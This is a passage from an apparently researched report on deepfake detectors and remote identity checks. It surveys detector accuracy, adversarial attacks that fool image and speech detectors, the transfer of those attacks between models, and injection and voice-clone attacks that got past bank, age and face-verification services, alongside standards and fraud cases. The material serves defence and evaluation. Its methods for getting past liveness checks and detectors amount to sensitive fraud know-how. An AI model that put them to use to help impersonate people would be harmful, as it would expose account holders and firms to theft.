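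Commercial products did better. The best were 78% accurate on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio. The best image product rarely raised false alarms but missed 29% of the fakes. The audio figure is probably too high, because when the researchers could not trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. But the whole collection is harder than average, since people tend to submit what they cannot judge for themselves.

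Chandra and colleagues then retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of the material and tested them on the rest. The best accuracy rose to 75% on video and 86% on audio, close to that of the commercial products, which suggests that the vendors' advantage comes mostly from their training data. Even after retraining, background music, which is often added to deepfakes, lowered the audio detectors' accuracy by 18% and raised their rate of missed fakes by 26%.

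More recent results vary widely. In *BabelFake* (2026), a test using talking-head video in five languages, the best detector had an AUC of 0.81 for English and 0.84 for Spanish. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 1B* (2026), the vendor Neural Defend reports much higher figures for its own product. Its accuracy was 97.84% on a standard set of images and 95.86% on images that had circulated on Reddit, lower mainly because it missed more fakes.

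Deshmukh and colleagues compared 36 image detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images. Commercial services had the best typical results. Some detectors ranked the images well but classified them poorly at the threshold their makers had set, so a high AUC does not guarantee good classification in use. The test is small, and its lead author also co-wrote a paper for Neural Defend, one of the vendors in the comparison.

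### Errors on unfamiliar speech

Speech researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of authentic recordings it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

The main shared test for detectors of fake speech is ASVspoof, a series of competitions. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth edition, which had 680,774 test recordings, about 80% of them fake. The fakes were of 16 kinds, and their makers had tuned many of them against stand-in detectors. Two detectors that had done well in earlier editions had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The best entry trained only on the competition's own data reached 8.61%, and the best that also used outside data reached 2.59%.

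Commercial detectors have since reached equal error rates below 1% on this dataset. Neural Defend's own paper, *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026), reports a rate of 0.14% for the company's audio product. It also cites rates of 0.38% to 0.79% for four competitors, taken from an academic-run leaderboard.

A detector that does well on one dataset may not do well on other recordings. For *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected real and fake speech by 180 public figures, in 14 languages, from seven social media platforms. They tested eleven research detectors, nine of which had error rates below 8% on an older ASVspoof dataset. On the new recordings, all eleven had rates between 40% and 50%. One detector's error rate rose from 0.15% to 49.40%, although the same network's rate was 27.65% when it was trained on a more varied dataset. Selvarajan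 and colleagues report that Neural Defend's product had less than half the error rate of the best published detector on these recordings, but they do not list the recordings among the datasets that the product handles almost perfectly.

A new type of generator can have the same effect. In *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026), two detectors with error rates of 8% to 9% on ASVspoof 5 had rates of 39% to 43% on fakes made with neural codecs, which compress sound with a learned model. Detectors trained only on the new fakes had error rates of about 20% on them, but 52% and 68% on ASVspoof 5. These detectors had partly learned to recognise particular codecs. If a phone service compressed its calls with one of those codecs, such a detector might flag honest callers as fake.

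### Rare fakes and false alarms

False alarms matter because authentic calls vastly outnumber fakes. Suppose that one call in 100,000 to a bank uses a cloned voice, and that the bank's detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of authentic calls. In 100,000 calls, it would catch the one fake with a probability of 95%, and it would also flag

99,999 × 1% ≈ 1,000 honest callers.

Staff would face about 1,000 false alarms for each fake call, and only about one alarm in 1,050 would be right. Catching every fake would barely change this proportion. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one authentic call in 105,000.

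The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common fakes are. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 assumed that 5% of recordings would be fake. At that rate, the same detector would catch 4,750 fakes in 100,000 calls and raise 950 false alarms, so five alarms in six would be correct. Neural Defend's product wrongly flagged 0.16% of the authentic speech in ASVspoof 5. If only one call in 100,000 were fake, even this low false-alarm rate would mean about 160 false alarms for each fake.

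Ordinary phone calls may produce more false alarms than clean recordings do. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) describes a detector that was nearly perfect on every kind of fake in ASVspoof 5. Most of its errors were on authentic speech compressed with a codec.

If an operator raises a detector's threshold to reduce false alarms, the fakes it still flags need a smaller perturbation to pass. In the earlier worked example, the attacker needed a budget of just over 5/255 to get past the linear detector. Raising that detector's threshold from 0 to +2, so that it flags only images with at least an 88% probability of being fake, reduces the required budget to less than 2/255.

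A badly chosen threshold can make a good detector useless. The organisers of the ASVspoof 5 competition set a threshold based on their assumptions about costs and the frequency of fakes. At that threshold, the best entry would have let every fake through. Its scores ranked the recordings well, but they all fell on the authentic side of the threshold. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers rescale such scores to match real probabilities.

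### The first attacks on images and video

Carlini and Farid attacked a detector that seemed to cope well with unfamiliar generators. It had learned from 720,000 training images, half of them from a single GAN, yet it recognised images from ten other generators with an AUC of about 0.95. Compression and blurring hardly affected it. With full access to the detector, the researchers tried several attacks:

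- Changing only the last binary digit of pixel values reduced the AUC to 0.0005. Half of the fakes passed after a change to just 1% of their pixels.
- A visible patch of noise, the same for every image and covering 1% of its area, reduced the AUC to 0.08.
- An adjustment to the generator's internal settings, which produced equally realistic faces, reduced the AUC to 0.17.

At an AUC of 0.0005, the detector scores an altered fake as more likely to be fake than an authentic image in only one of every 2,000 comparisons.

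In the black-box test, Carlini and Farid computed the changes on a smaller detector of their own, and the target's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.22. They knew in general how the target worked, and they trained their own detector on images made by the same GAN. A fraudster might not have that information about a commercial product.

Fooling the target detector took perturbations only about a tenth as large as those that fool an ordinary object classifier on images of the same size. This fits the earlier prediction that deepfake detectors would be especially fragile because they depend on faint patterns. The average perturbation also had a regular structure aligned with the 8 × 8 blocks of JPEG compression. The researchers suspected that the detector had partly learned a compression artefact in its training data instead of signs that an image was synthetic.

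They also doubted that real forgers need such precise attacks. Resizing, cropping or recompressing an image often lowered the detection rate by more than ten percentage points. Someone who only wants a realistic face for a false profile can upload different faces until one passes, which takes ten attempts on average against a detector that catches 90%. An impostor has less freedom because the face must be the victim's, but can still vary the pose, the lighting and the software. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark by the company Sumsub in which simple changes to image quality still defeated most open-source detectors.

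Hussain and colleagues tested their attacks on uncompressed and compressed video because compression can remove a faint perturbation. The table gives the share of fake-video frames that XceptionNet, a leading detector at the time, classified as authentic.

| Attack | Uncompressed | Compressed frame by frame |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 99.85% | 58.46% |
| Full access, averaged over distortions | 99.89% | 98.23% |
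| Queries that return scores | 94.73% | 63.69% |
| The same queries, averaged over distortions | 96.19% | 83.94% |

Averaging over blur, noise, shifts and resizing made the full-access attack survive compression, but the largest change to a pixel value grew from about one brightness step to about three. Even after heavy compression in H.264, a common format for online video, this attack succeeded on about 80% of frames.

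The query attacks are closer to a real attacker's position but would be slow. The version that best survives compression took an average of 2,153 queries per frame, so a ten-second clip at 30 frames a second would need about 650,000 queries.

Hussain and colleagues also computed perturbations on each of four detectors from the top three DFDC entries and tested them on the other three detectors. Success rates ranged from 12% to 94% without averaging. With averaging, they ranged from 33.5% to 99% and were highest between two networks with the same architecture. A single reusable perturbation fooled one unseen detector 94.5% of the time, but its budget was 40/255, five times the usual limit.

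### Recent attacks on images and speech

Thirteen teams competed to fool a varied set of image detectors, some of which they did not know in advance, in the AADD-2025 challenge, described in *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (Battiato, Casu and colleagues, 2025). Scores combined the number of detectors fooled with how closely each altered image resembled the original deepfake, so the winning total of 2,740 points cannot be read as a success rate. Altering the generator's internal code for an image worked better than altering the image's pixels. Combining gradients from several surrogate models also helped attacks transfer to other detectors, including vision transformers.

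The leading entries scored between 0.74 and 0.93 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical to the original deepfake. A score of 0.74 can mean a visible difference, but this would matter little in a fraud if the face still looked real and resembled the victim, because only the fraudster has the original for comparison.

For speech, Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested twelve detectors on five datasets. Six detectors work on the raw waveform and six on a spectrogram. The researchers compared simple edits with attacks that follow the detector's gradient. The table gives the average AUC.

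| Change to the audio | Waveform detectors | Spectrogram detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Pitch shift | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Filtering | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Random noise | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Coarser rounding of the signal | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.09 | about 0.35 |

With random noise added, the waveform detectors did little better than guessing. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which needs access to the model, had about the same effect, leaving an AUC of 0.51. A fraudster may therefore get past a weak detector without computing an adversarial perturbation. But some of the edits tested, such as pitch shifts of a full octave, would ruin an impersonation.

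The detectors were also weak before any attack, with an average AUC on ASVspoof 5 of 0.58 for the waveform group and 0.62 for the spectrogram group. When Uddin and colleagues retrained four of the better detectors on attacked audio, the average AUC under attack recovered to 0.76 and 0.83, slightly below what the same four had scored on unaltered audio.

ASVspoof 5 was the first edition of ASVspoof to include adversarial examples. Some of its fakes had passed through Malafide, a filter that attackers compute to make a detector accept synthetic speech. *Malafide* (2023), the paper that introduced the filter, tested it with access to the detector. The filter raised the error rate of a combined voice matcher and detector to 11.2% with one detector, but only to 1.6% with another that used features from a large pretrained speech model. Longer filters added audible reverberation and could make the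 voice less like the victim's.

The competition tested transfer, because its organisers made the fakes without access to the entrants' detectors. In later results, ordinary voice clones were harder to detect than adversarially filtered fakes. The detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had error rates from 0.48% to 7.74% depending on the kind of fake, with the highest for YourTTS, a voice cloner used without an adversarial filter. Neural Defend's product missed 302 fakes, 146 of them made with YourTTS, but caught at least 99.9% of the filtered fakes. Selvarajan and colleagues acknowledge that such tests do not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the detector.

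### Transfer between sixty detectors

The most systematic evidence on black-box attacks comes from Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 image detectors, one for every combination of six network architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on everyday objects or on face recognition) and five sets of deepfakes. Four of the sets each contained one type of manipulation: face swaps, transferred expressions, wholly synthetic faces or edited faces. The fifth contained all four.

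The researchers then took 2,000 fake images and perturbed each one separately against every detector, with a budget of 8/255. One of their two attacks was AutoAttack, a standard bundle of methods for testing robustness. The other combined Carlini and Wagner's approach with averaging over small rotations, shifts, resizing and noise. This produced 240,000 altered images. They tested the images made against each detector on the other 59, which gave 3,540 source-target pairs for each attack. The success rate counts only images that the target had correctly flagged before the attack.

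With full access to the target detector, AutoAttack succeeded on 99.78% of images and the averaged attack on 99.96%. When the researchers computed the perturbation on one detector and tested it on another, the mean success rate fell to 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for the averaged attack.

Individual pairs vary widely around these averages. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when the source and target shared one property, with the other measured properties held constant.

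| Shared property | AutoAttack | Averaged attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Type of deepfakes in training | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad type of architecture | 3.73 | 7.12 |

AutoAttack depends most on the exact network, while the averaged attack depends more on the two detectors' training data. Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on similar data learn similar fragile patterns, though they did not examine the patterns directly. Their explanation would fit the view of Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples partly exploit real regularities in data. Shared patterns would also help attackers, because many developers start from the same public pretrained networks, which attackers can use too.

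The researchers next tested attacks using many surrogates instead of one. They counted a success for an image if any altered version fooled the target. With all 59 other detectors and both attacks available, the mean success rate was 96.37%. In a stricter test, they excluded every surrogate that had the target's exact architecture or was trained on all of the target's training deepfakes. The mean rate was then 64.48%, and the averaged attack alone reached 62.59%.

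The figure of 64.48% is an upper bound for this set of surrogates and attacks, because the researchers chose the best version of each image after seeing the target's answers. Each target had 30 or 40 eligible surrogates, so with two attacks there were 60 or 80 versions of every image. Many weak attacks can add up to a high total. If each of 20 surrogates worked on an independent 5% of images, at least one would work on

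1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

of them. An attacker with a single attempt would not know which version to send, and would have a chance closer to the average for one surrogate.

Secrecy therefore protects a detector mainly when attackers cannot see its verdicts or cannot keep trying. A website that labels uploads as fake and accepts unlimited attempts lets an attacker try all 80 versions. A bank can make this much harder by showing the detector's score only to its staff, or by locking an account after a few failures.

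Stronger detectors might give different results. The 60 detectors had a mean AUC of 0.753 on a mixture of manipulations, and only 0.626 when the authentic images came from another dataset. Fakes that a weak detector catches may lie close to its threshold, where a small perturbation is enough to evade detection, so attacks could transfer less well to a good commercial product. But the study did not use the newest transfer methods, which do far better than older ones against ordinary image classifiers. A forger also may not need a perturbation against a detector with an AUC of 0.626, because it misses so many fakes.

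## Deepfakes against face and voice identity checks

A deepfake detector is at most one part of a remote identity check. A bank that opens accounts online also has to decide whether the customer's document is genuine, whether a live person is in front of the camera, and whether that person matches the document's portrait. A fraudster has to get past all of these checks, but can use a different method for each.

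### The stages of a check

The customer typically photographs an identity document and then records a selfie or a short video. The bank's app sends these to a verification company, whose models judge them and return a verdict. At later logins, the system usually compares a new selfie with a stored template, such as an embedding of the customer's face, instead of with the document. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) describes the core of the check with two functions:

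accept if FV(x, r) = Verified and LD(V) = Detected

Face verification (FV) compares one frame x with the reference portrait r. Liveness detection (LD) examines the whole video V. The table also includes the stages before and after these two.

| Stage | What the fraudster needs | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The fake arrives as if it were the camera's view of a customer | Presentation or injection |
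| Liveness check | The fake scores as a live person and performs any requested action | Evasion |
| Document check | A forged or stolen document passes as genuine | Forgery, and evasion if a model judges the document |
| Comparison | The face scores above the threshold against the portrait or template | Evasion of the matcher, unless the fake really resembles the victim |
| Verdict | The bank receives "accepted", whatever the models found | Output tampering |
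| Bank's decision | Nothing else about the application looks suspicious | Ordinary fraud |

### Why a likeness satisfies the matcher

A good deepfake satisfies the matcher because it really does show the victim's face. Developers of face-swap tools often train for exactly this, using an identity loss such as

1 − cos(E(G(a, r)), E(r))

where a is a frame of the person at the camera, r is a photograph of the person to imitate, G(a, r) is the swapped face, and E is an encoder of the kind that matchers use. The loss is small when the encoder places the swapped face close to the victim's photograph. A bank's matcher will probably place it there too, because its encoder has learned the same task.

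Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing is Living?*, measured how often this works on commercial services. They made each fake video from a single photograph of the victim, then compared it with another photograph of the same person. On two large Chinese cloud platforms, videos made with the two most effective deepfake methods matched 93% to 100% of the time. The videos contained no perturbation computed against the matcher, and adding one could have raised these rates very little.

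Wearers of the printed eyeglass frames had a harder task, because the matcher had to identify them as someone else while their faces still looked like their own. Adversarial examples are more useful against the liveness check. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that lit printed photographs of faces with coloured light chosen to mislead the models. The attack fooled the anti-spoofing model more than 96% of the time and the whole pipeline 88% of the time. Respondents to an accompanying survey considered visible but easy attacks a greater threat to commercial systems than imperceptible ones.

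### In front of the camera and behind it

A presentation attack can be crude. OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025) describes local government employees in Wenzhou who used printed masks of absent colleagues' faces to clock in for them.

Liveness checks are the main defence. Passive checks analyse an ordinary picture or video for signs of a fake, such as the fine pattern of a screen or the lack of small movements. Active checks require the customer to perform an action, such as blinking or turning their head. Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* reports that the best systems easily detect a fake shown on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

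A fake video that replaces the camera's feed shows none of the glare or screen pattern that can appear when a camera films a screen. A fraudster using a live face swap can also follow the check's instructions, because the software changes only the face.

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, recommends that banks verify the source of the video instead of relying on actions the user is asked to perform. Commercial services have often checked whether the user performed the action correctly but not whether the video was authentic. One way to verify the source is to look for software that imitates a camera, the subject of *Virtual camera detection* (2025). This is hard to do reliably on a device the fraudster controls, because the device can misreport what is connected to it.

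In device attestation, secure hardware inside the phone signs a statement that the operating system and the bank's app are unmodified, and the bank's server checks the signature. A fraudster with an unmodified phone then has to show the fake to the real camera, where liveness checks work best. Trusted capture hardware goes further by having the camera itself authenticate the pictures it sends. NIST's controls against injection include sensor authentication, protected channels to the server, and analysis of incoming files for signs of forgery. These methods are harder to apply when a customer uses an old phone or a web browser on a computer.

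A bank could also recognise the customer's own camera. Every image sensor has tiny manufacturing differences that leave a faint, stable noise pattern in its pictures. *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025) tested this with three cameras. Deepfakes made from the cameras' photographs passed a liveness check but failed the noise test. The liveness check was a simple one written for the study, based on blinking and eye movements, so the experiment is weak evidence about commercial checks. The method also can't help with new customers who have no registered camera.

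### How testers measure resistance

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection, uses two main error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that the system classifies as attacks.

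Testers calculate the APCER separately for each kind of fake, because an average can hide a serious weakness. If a system stops all of 1,000 printed photographs but accepts 25 of 50 silicone masks, its pooled error rate is 2.4%, while its APCER for masks is 50%. Neither rate includes the face comparison. For complete systems, the standard also defines the impostor attack presentation accept rate, which is the share of attacks that pass the liveness check and match the victim.

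These rates do not cover injection, in which an attacker sends a deepfake directly to the service. Li and colleagues tested injection on a German vendor's product that had passed ISO/IEC 30107-3 tests at two levels of difficulty. Of the deepfakes they sent, 84% passed the product's basic check and 82% passed the version that asks users to perform actions.

A European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, now covers the detection of injection attacks. It was ready in November 2024, according to CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), and commercial laboratories test products against it. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) describes one laboratory's tests at up to Level 3. Burt's *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (2026) reports that one vendor's product blocked every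 attack in another laboratory's assessment. Such a result applies only to the attacks the laboratory tried, and new deepfake tools may behave differently.

The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456, was still a working draft in mid-2026, with publication planned for 2027. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* distinguishes the fake from the method of getting it into the system, so a product may need defences against both. The draft leaves out presentation attacks, which already have their own standard. It also leaves out the evaluation of cryptographic components such as secure chips, so a passing result would not establish that a phone's attestation is sound. ISO has also approved work on a separate standard for testing deepfake detection in biometric systems, according to its *Biometric deepfake attack detection*.

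In the United States, certification under NIST's identity guidelines now includes injection detection, according to Biometric Update.

Most figures for the growth of injection attacks come from companies that sell defences against them. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* repeats a forecast of more than 4 billion attacks by 2028. That total includes replayed recordings, simulated devices and tampering with programming interfaces, so it is not a forecast of deepfakes, let alone successful fraud.

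### Government tests of each part

The US Department of Homeland Security tests each part of an identity check separately in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. Face matching did best. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes a test of 16 vendors with 1,632 volunteers. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten systems met all the minimum thresholds and five met the stricter goals.

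Document checks did much worse, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Only two of seven systems met the security threshold. One system rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones.

A forged document can make a deepfake unnecessary. Fraudsters who replace the portrait with their own can pass the liveness check and the face comparison using their own faces. Reading the chip in a modern passport or identity card prevents this. The issuing state has digitally signed the chip's data, including the portrait, so replacing the portrait makes the signature invalid. Reading the chip does not stop a deepfake of the document's rightful holder, and customers without a suitable document or phone will need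 another way to prove their identity to the bank.

The results for liveness checks fell between those for matching and documents. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives figures for 18 systems. Three of the six active systems met at least the threshold for APCER, but only one of the 12 passive systems did. That passive system had an APCER of 1.7% and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, slightly more than the test allowed.

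Low light can make identity checks reject many more genuine users. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive systems on pictures of 634 volunteers, taken with three models of phone. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. Seven systems kept that rate below 3% on every phone in office light with staff helping, four did when an app took the picture automatically, and one did in low light. The worst combination of system and phone rejected 66% of genuine users in low light.

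An operator who receives complaints about such rejections may loosen the threshold, which weakens security. NIST's 2023 evaluation of passive systems did not examine the effects of lighting or automatic capture.

The department's published liveness results concern presentation attacks. In *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, Kimery (September 2026) reported that the department was extending its tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents.

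### Tests with injected deepfakes

Li and colleagues carried out the best-known early test of injected deepfakes. They attacked services from six leading Chinese vendors without any knowledge of the models. Some services checked a still image or a silent video, while others required the user to read out digits or move their head.

For silent video, the researchers combined 40 victims' photographs with five videos of other people. The best deepfake method for each of the five vendors tested passed the entire check at least 40% of the time, and over 90% of the time at one vendor. Requests for digits or movements added little protection. One vendor claimed to check that the lips matched the words, but its service accepted videos in which the lips did not move. On another service, up to 80% of deepfakes passed a check that required random head movements.

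Most of the vendors had no deepfake detection at the time, and the detection that existed did not work well. On one platform, about 60% of the fake videos from one method passed the detector, compared with 37% of real videos from a research dataset. The researchers also successfully attacked four apps that used such services, belonging to an airline, an insurer, a financial company and a city government. They did so with the consent of volunteers who had opened accounts.

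One experiment produced deepfakes that come close to being adversarial examples. The researchers trained a deepfake generator together with a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish the generator's fakes from real videos. The generator learns to fool the discriminator, which stands in for a detector. The training increased the share of videos that passed one vendor's deepfake detection from 33% to 46%, although people could see no difference. The vendor's detector evidently relied on some of the same traces as the discriminator. However, the researchers did not need this training to defeat the checks, since a third of the deepfakes passed without it.

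Services deployed in 2026 still had similar weaknesses. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) tested ten companies that estimate age from a selfie for European adult websites, and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three attempts. Showing a fake to the camera worked against five companies, injecting it through a simulated phone worked against nine, and injecting it through a real phone with altered system software worked against seven.

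| Type of fake | Companies it fooled, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Live face filter, such as an ageing effect | 9 |
| Live deepfake | 8 |
| Recorded video of an adult | 8 |
| 3D model of a face | 7 |
| Still photograph | 4 |
| Video game character | 4 |

Face filters did slightly better than deepfakes, and a recorded video did equally well. These checks are easier to fool than a bank's, because they accept any adult face and don't compare it with a portrait. But the results still apply to the liveness stage, where most of the companies failed to recognise that the video had not come from a camera.

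Two of the companies flashed random colours on the screen and checked their reflections on the user's face. This stopped recorded videos, since nobody can know the colours in advance, but an attacker who generated the video live on a simulated phone could still pass the check.

However, a well-designed challenge can make a live face swap easier to detect. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 sessions with injected face swaps, made by six volunteers with two public tools. The system challenged users to perform random actions while a deepfake detector examined the video. It accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%).

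The detector was not trained on either tool's output. Its AUC was 0.878 when the volunteers held still and rose to 0.988 when averaged over the requested actions, probably because turning or covering a face exposes errors that a front view hides. Against one tool, which had a setting that keeps hands in front of the swapped face, the AUC fell from 0.910 with the face still to 0.840 with it partly covered.

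Each action also took longer in the attacks, by a median of one second within each volunteer's sessions. Completion time alone gave an AUC of 0.732. A bank could combine this signal with others, but a faster computer or a slower honest customer would weaken it. The study was small and excluded sessions that timed out, so the error rates may differ in daily use.

### From the verdict to the bank's decision

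An attacker may not need a fake if the phone decides whether the check has succeeded. Anyone who controls the phone can change that decision before it reaches the bank, an attack called output tampering. In *The Living Dead*, Wang, Luo and Lau (2023) analysed 18 software kits that add face checks to Android apps and presented attacks on such kits that use no deepfakes.

The verification company can prevent this by checking the original video on its own server and sending a signed verdict directly to the bank's server. An attacker then can't change the verdict on the phone. The phone still supplies the video, so the server also needs protection against injected video.

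The bank can then weigh the result against other evidence. NIST describes checks on whether someone has recently moved the phone number to a new device, how long the customer has held the account or number, and whether the postal address is a known virtual mailbox. The bank can also write to an address it has already confirmed, so that the real person learns of the application. Even a perfect deepfake does not help a fraudster pass these checks, but they are weaker when the fraudster has also taken over the victim's phone number or email account.

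### Voice login

Speaker verification works like face matching, but compares embeddings of two voice recordings, one from enrolment and one from the current call. Some systems require the caller to say a fixed phrase, while others use the caller's ordinary conversation with an employee.

A cloned voice can pass this test for the same reason that a face swap passes a face matcher. Many systems therefore add a detector of fake speech, called a spoofing countermeasure, and accept the caller only if both scores are high enough. The audio reaches the bank over a telephone line, so the bank usually has no trusted microphone or app to check, and it can't easily tell whether a clone was played into the phone or fed directly into the call.

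In February 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox reported in Vice that he had used a synthetic copy of his voice and his date of birth to get into his own Lloyds Bank account, where he could see his balance and recent transactions. He made the copy with a widely available cloning service and did not need to attack the voice check's model.

Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo went further in 2023, in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*. They identified traces that countermeasures use to recognise synthetic speech and altered the clones to remove them. Against the weaker systems, up to 99% of attacks succeeded within six attempts. Against Amazon Connect, a commercial call-centre service, about 10% succeeded in a single four-second attempt and over 40% in less than 30 seconds of trying. If attempts are independent, five of them with a 10% chance each give

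1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

so a limit on attempts would have removed much of the risk. These altered clones are both deepfakes and adversarial examples, and they offer the clearest evidence that alteration can help against a voice check with a countermeasure.

Newer voice cloning gets past the comparison stage even more easily. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports high success rates for all three cloning systems it tested against a leading speaker verification model. The model falsely accepted only 0.01% of ordinary impostors, but the clones' average cosine similarity to the victim was above 0.55, close to the 0.6 to 0.8 typical of two genuine recordings of one person. A threshold high enough to exclude most clones would therefore also reject many customers.

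Only the countermeasure is then left to stop the clone. In the same study, an older countermeasure had an equal error rate of 12.43%, and a neural one had a rate of 2.14%. Both were tested on speech similar to their training data, and such detectors often do much worse on unfamiliar recordings.

Banks have responded partly by testing more detectors. *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox* (Liang, 2026) describes trials under the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's banking regulator. HSBC is testing fraud defences in the sandbox, and Ping An reports more than 96% accuracy for deepfake detection. This self-reported accuracy figure does not show how many of the errors were missed fakes.

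Another response is to stop accepting a voice or face alone as proof of identity. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow a biometric for login only together with a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone or security key. Those rules are for US government services, but a bank that follows the same principle would not give access to an account based only on Cox's voice clone and a date of birth.

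### Documented cases

The best-known fraud against a face check began in China in 2018, when fraudsters started impersonating people on a local government tax platform. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, includes it in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The fraudsters bought high-definition photographs and personal data on a black market, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. They turned the photographs into videos, which they injected into the face check, according to PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the MITRE record. Access to the tax system then let them issue false invoices through a shell company.

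The newspaper values the false invoices at $76.2 million, while AVID, a public database of AI failures, records that the fraudsters collected $77 million. They may have received less, since invoices are not always paid in full.

AVID also files the case under "Adversarial Example". None of these accounts mentions a perturbation computed to mislead the model. The fraudsters used a moving likeness of the victim and bypassed the camera, so the case is better described as a deepfake injection attack. The label could easily mislead anyone who counts entries in such databases to estimate how often criminals use adversarial examples.

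*MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports a newer ATLAS case in which employees of iProov, a biometrics company, injected a live face swap into a mobile identity check and completed it under a false identity. The demonstration took place in a test environment, and iProov has an interest in publicising such attacks because it sells protection against them.

ATLAS does document a genuine adversarial attack on a commercial face identification service. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes how MITRE's testers gained access through a valid account, then used a physical object to make the service misidentify someone. The exercise was authorised, and nobody lost money.

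## Deepfake fraud against people

A fraudster who persuades an employee with payment access to send money does not need to steal that access or get past a face or voice check. The bank receives a genuine instruction from its customer. Criminals used this method by email and phone long before deepfakes existed, and synthetic faces and voices have changed some parts of the fraud much more than others.

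### How the fraud works

The fraudster poses as someone whose instructions the employee would normally follow, such as the chief executive. The request concerns a confidential deal, which gives the employee a reason not to ask colleagues, and it is urgent, which leaves little time to question it. A second impostor, often a supposed lawyer, then confirms the story, so it seems to come from two independent people. Once the payment arrives, accomplices move it through other accounts, often abroad, before a bank can freeze it.

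None of these steps requires AI. The US Department of Justice accused one man of taking more than $1 million between May 2021 and February 2023 by posing as senior leaders of investment firms, mostly before cheap voice cloning was widely available. The table shows where synthetic media helps.

| Step | What the fraudster needs | Effect of synthetic media |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted identity | A face or voice that the victim accepts | Much cheaper, since public recordings are often enough |
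| Secret, urgent request | A plausible story, and a victim with authority to pay | Little |
| Confirmation by a second person | Another believable identity | Cheaper if the victim knows the person, little otherwise |
| Moving the money | Bank accounts, accomplices and a way to cash out | Little, unless deepfakes help to open the accounts |

A convincing likeness now costs very little. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, mention a commercial service that clones voices for as little as $5 a month. In January 2024, a magician received $150 for using the service to make a fake recording of President Biden, which an automated phone campaign played to voters in New Hampshire.

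Laundering the money takes as much work with deepfakes as without them. In one case of ordinary email fraud and romance scams, with losses of more than $50 million, the US Department of Justice alleged that the accused group used shell companies in several countries. Some of its middlemen, including escrow lawyers and earlier victims, did not know what they were handling.

### Arup, 2024

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message, apparently from the company's UK-based finance chief, about a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put the doubts aside. A video conference that seemed to include the finance chief and other colleagues probably helped persuade the employee. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), police told the news agency AFP that everyone else on the call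 was an imitation made from video and audio on YouTube.

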